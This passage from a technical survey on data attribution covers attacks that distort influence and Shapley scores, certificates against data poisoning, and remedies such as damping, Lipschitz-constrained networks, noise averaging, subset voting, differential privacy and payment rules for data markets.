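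They also found a manipulation that doesn't change accuracy. Multiplying all the weights of a two-class logistic regression by a positive constant keeps every predicted label the same, but changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the influence scores. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1 and two training examples with positive labels, whose inputs are 2 and 0.3. Each example's influence is proportional to its input times the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This product is 0.238 for the first example and 0.128 for the second. Tripling the weight changes the products to 0.005 and 0.087, which reverses their order. The Hessian also changes, but in a one-weight model this multiplies both scores by the same number.

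Yadav and colleagues applied this scaling to a method that uses influence scores to reweight training data and make a second model fairer. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The scaling increased this gap by as much as 16%, while the second model's accuracy stayed about the same.

An auditor with the training data can detect both manipulations in a regularised convex model by checking whether the gradient of the training objective is close to zero. If the objective has curvature of at least 0.01 everywhere and its gradient has length 0.0001, the parameters are within 0.01 of the honest solution. Yadav and colleagues suggest such a check, as well as cryptographic proofs of honest training. The gradient check is weaker in a deep network because a dishonest trainer could choose among many minima.

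### One participant in distributed training

In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only a parameter update to a central server, which combines the updates. Gao and colleagues tested whether one dishonest participant out of ten could raise its score under a federated version of the Shapley value. The attacker sees its own data and the shared model that the server sends out in each round. It uses a pretrained image generator to add synthetic examples of classes that are rare or missing in its data.

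The experiments covered three image datasets, with three network architectures for each. The attacker was always the participant with the lowest score in an honest run, and the attack moved it from tenth place to between second and seventh. Its share of the total score rose to between 7% and 17%, compared with 10% under an equal division. The percentage increase means little because the scores are shifted so that the lowest is zero, and the attacker's starting share was at or near zero in eight of the nine cases. Participants who already ranked highly generally had less to gain.

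Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves accuracy, but in their results accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1 points. The largest rise was on CIFAR-10, where the attacker moved from tenth to sixth. The attacker's higher score there may be partly deserved, since the synthetic examples could have filled a real gap in the training data. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, one attacker rose from tenth to fifth while accuracy fell by 3.6 points, so the higher score is harder to justify as reflecting a real contribution.

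A standard defence that discards updates far from the rest caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, whereas choosing a participant at random would have caught it in 10%. The defence does poorly because the attack keeps its updates similar in direction and size to those of honest participants.

### Which guarantees would have applied

Some of these attacks fall within a guarantee that is too loose to prevent them, and others fall outside every guarantee discussed so far.

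| Attack | Closest guarantee | Why it does not prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Edited dog and fish images | Limit on parameter movement in a regularised convex model | The edit is large when measured in features |
| Inflated payments, logistic regression | Bound on the change in an influence score | The edit is too large, and payment depends on a top-100 threshold |
| Inflated payments, neural networks | TRAK certificate | The loss is not convex, and retraining changes the features that the certificate treats as fixed |
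| Altered model | Bounds for changed data | The attacker changes the parameters, not the data |
| Dishonest participant | Lipschitz stability bound on Shapley values | The loss is not convex, and the bound's distance is infinite between examples with different labels |

The strength of the penalty determines whether the first guarantee is useful. In the earlier logistic model with λ = 0.01, moving one of the 1,800 examples a distance of 1 in feature space shifts the parameters by at most 0.083, a limit that would protect any prediction not close to the decision boundary. When λ is 0.0001, the limit rises to 8.3, even if the parameters stay within the same range, and would protect hardly any predictions.

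In the payment attack on logistic regression, changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.03 gives an edit of Euclidean length 0.84, about 9% of the length of a typical digit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the earlier logistic model, where inputs have length at most 1, the bound allows an edit of length 0.09 to move a score by 13.5, about six times a typical score. An image could move from the middle of the ranking to the top without violating the bound.

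The top-100 rule can also turn a small change in score into a large change in payment. If the 100th-highest score is 3.00 and a seller's image scores 2.95, raising the image's score by 2% takes its payment from nothing to the full amount. If payment were proportional to score, the same edit would earn only about 2% more. The ranking-certificate rule could guarantee that an image stays out of the top 100 after such an edit, but only if its score is far enough below the threshold. Wang et al. report payments but not scores, so their results do not show how much of the inflation came from small score increases that moved images into the top 100.

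### Certificates against data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers can try to prove a limit on the damage that any permitted change could do, instead of testing particular attacks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes the worst case exactly for small linear models.

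The possible data changes, every step of training and the final predictions can be written as one optimisation problem. Some of its variables are numbers, such as the parameters, and others are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a particular label. A solver then bounds the worst case from both sides. Every valid solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. Solving an easier version with looser constraints gives a limit on the damage any permitted attack can do. When the two bounds meet, the solver has proved that the best attack it found is the worst case.

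The method covers edits of limited size, changed labels and, within a stated range of inputs, complete replacement of some training examples. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on models with a single linear layer, trained on between 80 and 320 examples. On Halfmoons, a synthetic two-class dataset with 100 training examples, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. The number of possible label choices rises from about 75 million for five labels to about 1.2 billion for six. For six or more, the method still gave a valid limit on the damage, but not necessarily the exact worst case. Earlier, more scalable certification methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in these experiments.

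The certificate holds for one random seed and one order of the training data. It covers predictions or training loss, not attribution scores, which can be unstable even when every predicted label is certified.

Certificates for accuracy could be used to limit leave-one-out scores, but the limits would usually be too wide. Suppose the certificates prove that accuracy stays between 90% and 95% for the model trained on all the data, and between 89% and 94% for the model trained without example i. The leave-one-out score of i then lies between −0.04 and 0.06, so its sign is uncertain. A single optimisation problem that included both training runs could bound the difference directly. This would give tighter limits because the same data changes would affect both runs, but it would roughly double the size of a problem that is already hard to solve for 100 examples. For an exact Shapley value with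 100 examples, the problem would have to include about 10³⁰ training runs.

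## Making scores less sensitive, and what it costs

If scores are too sensitive, an engineer can modify the formula, the network, or how the scores are computed or used. Each of the main technical remedies limits how much one kind of change can affect the scores, but doesn't limit the effect of others.

| Remedy | What it limits | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | How far H⁻¹ can magnify a gradient | Changes in the gradients themselves | Removes real influence in flat directions |
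| Lipschitz-constrained network | Change in the output when the input changes | Change in the parameter gradients | Special architecture, often lower accuracy |
| Averaging over input noise | Change in the averaged score when the test input changes | The original score; changes to training data | Thousands of gradients per test input |
| Voting over random subsets | Effect of replacing a few training examples | Changes to the test input or the scored example | Many retrainings on less data |
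| Differential privacy | Effect of any one record on the published scores | Changes to many records at once | Noise as large as the scores |

### Damping and regularisation

Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it. In the earlier two-feature example, the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.0001, and the test and training examples both had features (1, 0.01). Setting λ = 0.01 reduces the formula's multiplier for the second feature from 10,000 to 1/0.0101, or about 99. Adding 0.01 to the training example's second feature then raises the score by about 0.01 instead of 1.

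Damping also lowers the score from 2 to 1, because half of it came from the flat direction. The score of a training example with features (1.5, 0) falls only from 1.5 to 1.49, so damping reverses the order of the two examples. If deleting the first example would move the model a long way in the flat direction, the damped ranking is more stable but wrong.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of retraining with that penalty, which ordinary retraining does not include. Regularisation avoids this mismatch because its penalty applies both before and after the deletion. But regularisation changes the model, and too strong a penalty worsens the model's predictions.

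Damping guarantees a multiplier of at most 1/λ only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports that most of the eigenvalues for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST lay between −0.01 and 0.01. If one of them is −0.0099, its multiplier without damping is about 101 in size. Damping of 0.01 moves the eigenvalue to 0.0001 and raises the multiplier to 10,000.

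Many methods replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, so the limit of 1/λ holds. Typical values of λ run from 0.001 to 0.1, so the limit on the multiplier is still between 10 and 1,000. Fu and colleagues add that the λ that gives the most useful scores rarely gives a strict enough bound.

Another option is to ignore small eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues did this in their comparison of Hessian approximations, discarding every eigenvalue with a magnitude below 0.0001, because damping would have biased the comparison. However, a cut-off can itself create instability. An eigenvalue of 0.000101 has a multiplier of about 9,900, but if a slight change in the data lowers it to 0.000099, the multiplier drops to zero. Hong and colleagues did not test other cut-offs. EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues by measuring the curvature along each direction, makes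 the scores more accurate but does not limit how much they can change.

Stronger regularisation often makes the scores more accurate too. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reviews earlier experiments in which a larger λ brought influence scores closer to the measured effects, and others in which errors grew for networks that were deep or trained without weight decay. However, Epifano and colleagues argue that regularisation alone is not enough.

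Scores for groups of examples may depend less on the choice of λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for a two-layer network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, then compared the predicted effects of removing groups with the effects measured by retraining. The rank correlation between the two stayed nearly constant for scores that account for interactions within a group and was somewhat less steady for scores that ignore them. The rankings themselves may still have changed, since two different rankings can be equally accurate.

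### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Ten layers that each double distances could together stretch them by a factor of 1,024. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's is too.

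Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce such a limit. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes each weight matrix towards the permitted set, though the matrix may not reach it. The second uses a formula that turns any set of free parameters into a permitted matrix. The third restricts the optimiser to steps that lead from one permitted matrix to another. The second and third enforce the limit exactly, apart from rounding error.

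With a Lipschitz constant L, a classifier's label cannot change under any edit shorter than

(highest class score − second-highest) / (√2 × L)

For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The ordinary network's lead over the second-placed class falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an edit of size 0.24 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about one level on the 0–255 scale.

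Researchers judge these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way within a stated radius. Brau and colleagues report that artificially generated training images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8%, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained constrained networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network keeps 74% accuracy under known attacks, but without proof that a better attack would fail.

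The constraint does not suit every architecture. Standard attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The software can also be wrong. One implementation reported certifying 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on most of them.

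Even a correct Lipschitz certificate does not bound influence scores. The function |x − b| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in x for every value of the parameter b, but its derivative with respect to b jumps from 1 to −1 as x rises past b. If b is 0.5, moving a test input from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses the sign of every training example's influence on the output. Bounding an influence score requires a limit on how fast the parameter gradients change with the input, and no such limit exists when they jump. The earlier bound on scores computed by retraining still applies.

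Some networks also have a fixed Lipschitz constant with respect to their parameters. This limits the length of the gradients, which helps control one factor in the influence bound, but a short gradient can still change direction abruptly.

Kreer and colleagues' method offers a way round the problem, because it uses no parameter gradients in the score. They draw many sets of parameters close to the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss, and define

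score(train, test) = −covariance of the two examples' losses across the sampled networks

When the loss is nearly quadratic, this is close to a damped influence score. Now suppose that every sampled network's test loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. An edit of length ε then changes each network's test loss by at most Lε, and the score by at most

(standard deviation of the training example's loss) × Lε

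The score cannot exceed the product of the two losses' standard deviations. If the test loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 and L is 1, an edit of length 0.01 can therefore move the score by at most a tenth of its largest possible size. This limit holds only if the sampling respects the constraint on the layers.

The method must compute each sampled network's loss on every training and test example. With 1,000 sampled networks and 50,000 training examples, this requires 50 million evaluations on the training set. Kreer and colleagues report that accuracy is steady across a wide range of settings, but they warn that sampling around a deep network's parameters can be biased and that there is no rigorous way yet to choose how close the samples should stay to the trained parameters.

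### Averaging over noise

Averaging a score over noisy copies of the test input gives a guarantee for any network. Let s(x) be the score, clipped so that its highest and lowest possible values differ by at most R. Define the averaged score as the mean of s(x + σZ), where Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. The bound takes three steps:

1. Moving x in a direction u, where u has length 1, changes the averaged score at a rate equal to the mean of s(x + σZ) × (u·Z), divided by σ.
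2. The mean of u·Z is zero, so subtracting the midpoint of the range from s does not alter this rate. After the subtraction, s is never larger than R/2 in size.
3. The average size of u·Z is √(2/π), so the rate is at most (R/2) × √(2/π)/σ, which equals

R / (σ√(2π))

This is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the averaged score. The proof doesn't require convexity or a bound on parameter gradients, and it holds even if the original score is discontinuous.

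If scores run from −5 to 5 and σ is 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is about 40, so an edit of length 0.01 can move the averaged score by at most 0.4, or 4% of the range. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes each pixel by about 25 levels and typically has length 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. Getting this bound therefore takes noise about 550 times the length of the edit.

The bound does not help against larger edits. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels is an edit of length 1.74. Limiting its effect to a tenth of the score's range would require σ = 6.9, several times the full range of pixel values, and that much noise would hide the image.

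Engineers also have to estimate the average by sampling. When R is 10, a standard bound requires about 38,000 noisy copies to estimate one score's true average to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. Halving the error quadruples that number. Achieving the same accuracy and confidence for 1,000 training examples at once takes about 73,000 copies, less than twice as many, because each copy's gradient can be used to score every example.

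The guarantee applies to the averaged score, which can describe the original image poorly. In the earlier model x + θ sin(100x), averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 makes the derivative with respect to θ effectively zero everywhere. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that changing θ has no effect on the output, when it has a large effect that depends on the exact input.

### Voting over random subsets

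The same idea works for training data if the random change is deleting examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers find a circuit by running the network on a set of examples, and swapping a few of those examples can change which parts they select. In the vision experiments, Anani and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets, deleting each example with probability 0.6, and searched for the circuit on every subset. They kept a neuron if more than 95% of the searches selected it, excluded it if more than 95% did not, and made no decision otherwise.

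Let p be the deletion probability and τ the share of votes required. The number of edits r that the vote can withstand follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all the affected examples, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the edits.
2. The share of votes for a neuron can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ.
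3. A share above τ stays above one-half if pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the condition holds for one edit (0.6 ≥ 0.55) but not for two (0.36 < 0.55). The language experiments used larger datasets, which allowed more deletion, and the method could certify up to 59 edits.

Anani and colleagues state that the decision on a certified neuron cannot change, which is slightly more than this argument proves. The argument shows only that the decision keeps more than half of the votes, so the neuron can still lose its certificate. Suppose a search always selects a neuron unless one particular image is present. Without the image, the neuron gets 100% of the votes. Adding the image lowers its share to 60%, and the method no longer makes a decision.

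An engineer could apply the method to data attribution by taking a vote on whether a training example belongs in the top five for a test input, counting only the subsets that contain that example. The vote would withstand edits of any size to other examples, including full replacement. The guarantee would also cover a deep network retrained from scratch, which the TRAK certificate does not.

This would take much more computation than it does for circuits. Anani and colleagues needed only about 2.4 times the usual running time for 1,000 subsets, because the network stayed fixed and they could reuse its computations. If the scores have to reflect retraining, every subset needs its own trained model.

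Protecting against a large seller would also require deleting almost all the data from each subset. If a seller supplies 500 of 50,000 images and τ = 0.95, withstanding 500 edits requires a deletion probability of about 0.9988, which leaves about 60 images in each subset. We could learn little about a model trained on 50,000 images from one trained on 60, and only about one subset in 840 would contain any given image. The method looks more practical for protecting against a handful of corrupted records.

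### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a stability guarantee designed to protect people's data. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance for failure. The factor is e raised to a number called the privacy budget, so a budget of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7 and a budget of 4 allows about 55. The usual way to meet the condition is to add noise in proportion to the sensitivity, the largest change one record could cause.

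Making scores less sensitive conflicts with the purpose of an attribution score, which is to show the effect of one record. In Fu and colleagues' MNIST network, most influence scores were close to zero, some as small as 0.00001, while a few were around 10. Clipping the scores at a low value makes the sensitivity small but gives the most influential examples the same score. Clipping at a high value preserves the differences between them but requires noise far larger than most scores. Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score.

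Shapley values have the same problem. When Fu and colleagues flipped one label in a small dataset of handwritten digits, the largest change was between 4.6 and 4.9 times the average size of a value for three common estimators. Sampling only subsets of one fixed size lowered this ratio to about 1.0, while the simplest form of random sampling raised it above 100. At a ratio of 4.6 and a privacy budget of 1, publishing even one value with the standard method would mean adding noise that averages 4.6 times the size of a typical value.

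Flipping one label gives only a lower bound on the sensitivity, so the noise required could be even larger. But some of the measured change may come from sampling error, especially where the ratio exceeds 100, or from the flipped example's own value, which should change.

A less demanding arrangement is to tell each owner only the score of their own record. The score may then depend freely on that record, and only the other records need privacy protection. Fu and colleagues show that TracIn fits this arrangement if the model is trained privately, by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise at every step. TracIn then uses only the owner's record, a public test example and parameters that are already private, so computing the score causes no further privacy loss. Influence functions and TRAK do not fit because they also need the Hessian or a similar matrix computed from everyone's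 data.

To measure the loss of accuracy, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without the privacy noise. They compared the 100 highest-scoring training images under TracIn and under a Shapley-style score computed during a single training run.

| Privacy budget | Overlap, TracIn | Overlap, Shapley-style score |
|---|---|---|
| 68 (almost no privacy) | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
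| 4 | 47% | 41% |

Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 images would overlap by about 0.2%, so the private scores keep a good deal of information. But around half of each list changes, which is too much for a payment rule based on the top 100. The overlap hardly depends on the privacy budget, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference. Comparing two runs without noise would settle whether it does. Detecting mislabelled images worked almost as well with private training as without it, presumably because that task needs only a rough separation between two groups.

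In a data market, the guarantee also weakens as a participant controls more records. A budget of 4 for one record becomes 400 for 100 records, which gives no protection against a seller who edits 100 images at once.

Fu and colleagues conclude that it is better to choose a utility that limits each record's effect from the start. One example is a score based on a nearest-neighbour classifier that ignores training examples beyond a set distance and guesses at random when none are close enough. This makes the score's sensitivity predictable, but the score measures an example's value to that classifier, which may differ from its value to the deep network the buyer trains.

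### Reporting and paying

Users can also reduce the harm from unstable scores without changing the scores, most simply by reporting an interval and stating which changes it covers. If five retrainings give an example an average score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a 95% interval for the long-run average is about 1.5 to 2.5. If an adversarial search on the test image moves the score by another 0.3, users should report that figure separately and note that a better search might find a larger change. When the interval for the difference between two scores includes zero, users should treat the two examples as tied.

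Grouping examples reduces relative random error. If 100 examples have similar scores and independent errors, their total score is 100 times as large as a single score, but the error is only 10 times as large, so the relative error falls by a factor of 10. Grouping by seller also suits payments, since the order of a seller's examples doesn't affect the seller's earnings. The group's score should come from removing the whole group, or from a method that accounts for interactions. Otherwise the seller could earn almost nothing for near-duplicates. Grouping doesn't protect against a seller who edits all its examples in the same direction, because those changes add up instead of cancelling.

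Payment rules should avoid sharp cut-offs. Under the top-100 rule, raising an image's score from 2.95 by 2% earned the full amount instead of nothing. If payment instead rises steadily from zero at a score of 2.5 to the full amount at 3.5, the same edit raises the payment from 45% to 51% of the full amount. The buyer then pays for more examples and may have to scale down the payments to stay within a budget. A gradual rule also doesn't protect against large changes in score, since an attacker who can raise a score from 2 to 4 still gets the full amount.

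A cap on each seller's share of payments limits the gain from large changes. In the attack on logistic regression by Wang et al., capping the seller's share of payments at twice its share of the data would have held it to 1.8% instead of 6.31%. Splitting the data among several accounts would not evade this cap, but adding worthless examples would raise it, so the buyer would need to check for them. The cap would also underpay an honest seller whose few records are exceptionally valuable, such as a hospital with the only cases of a rare disease.
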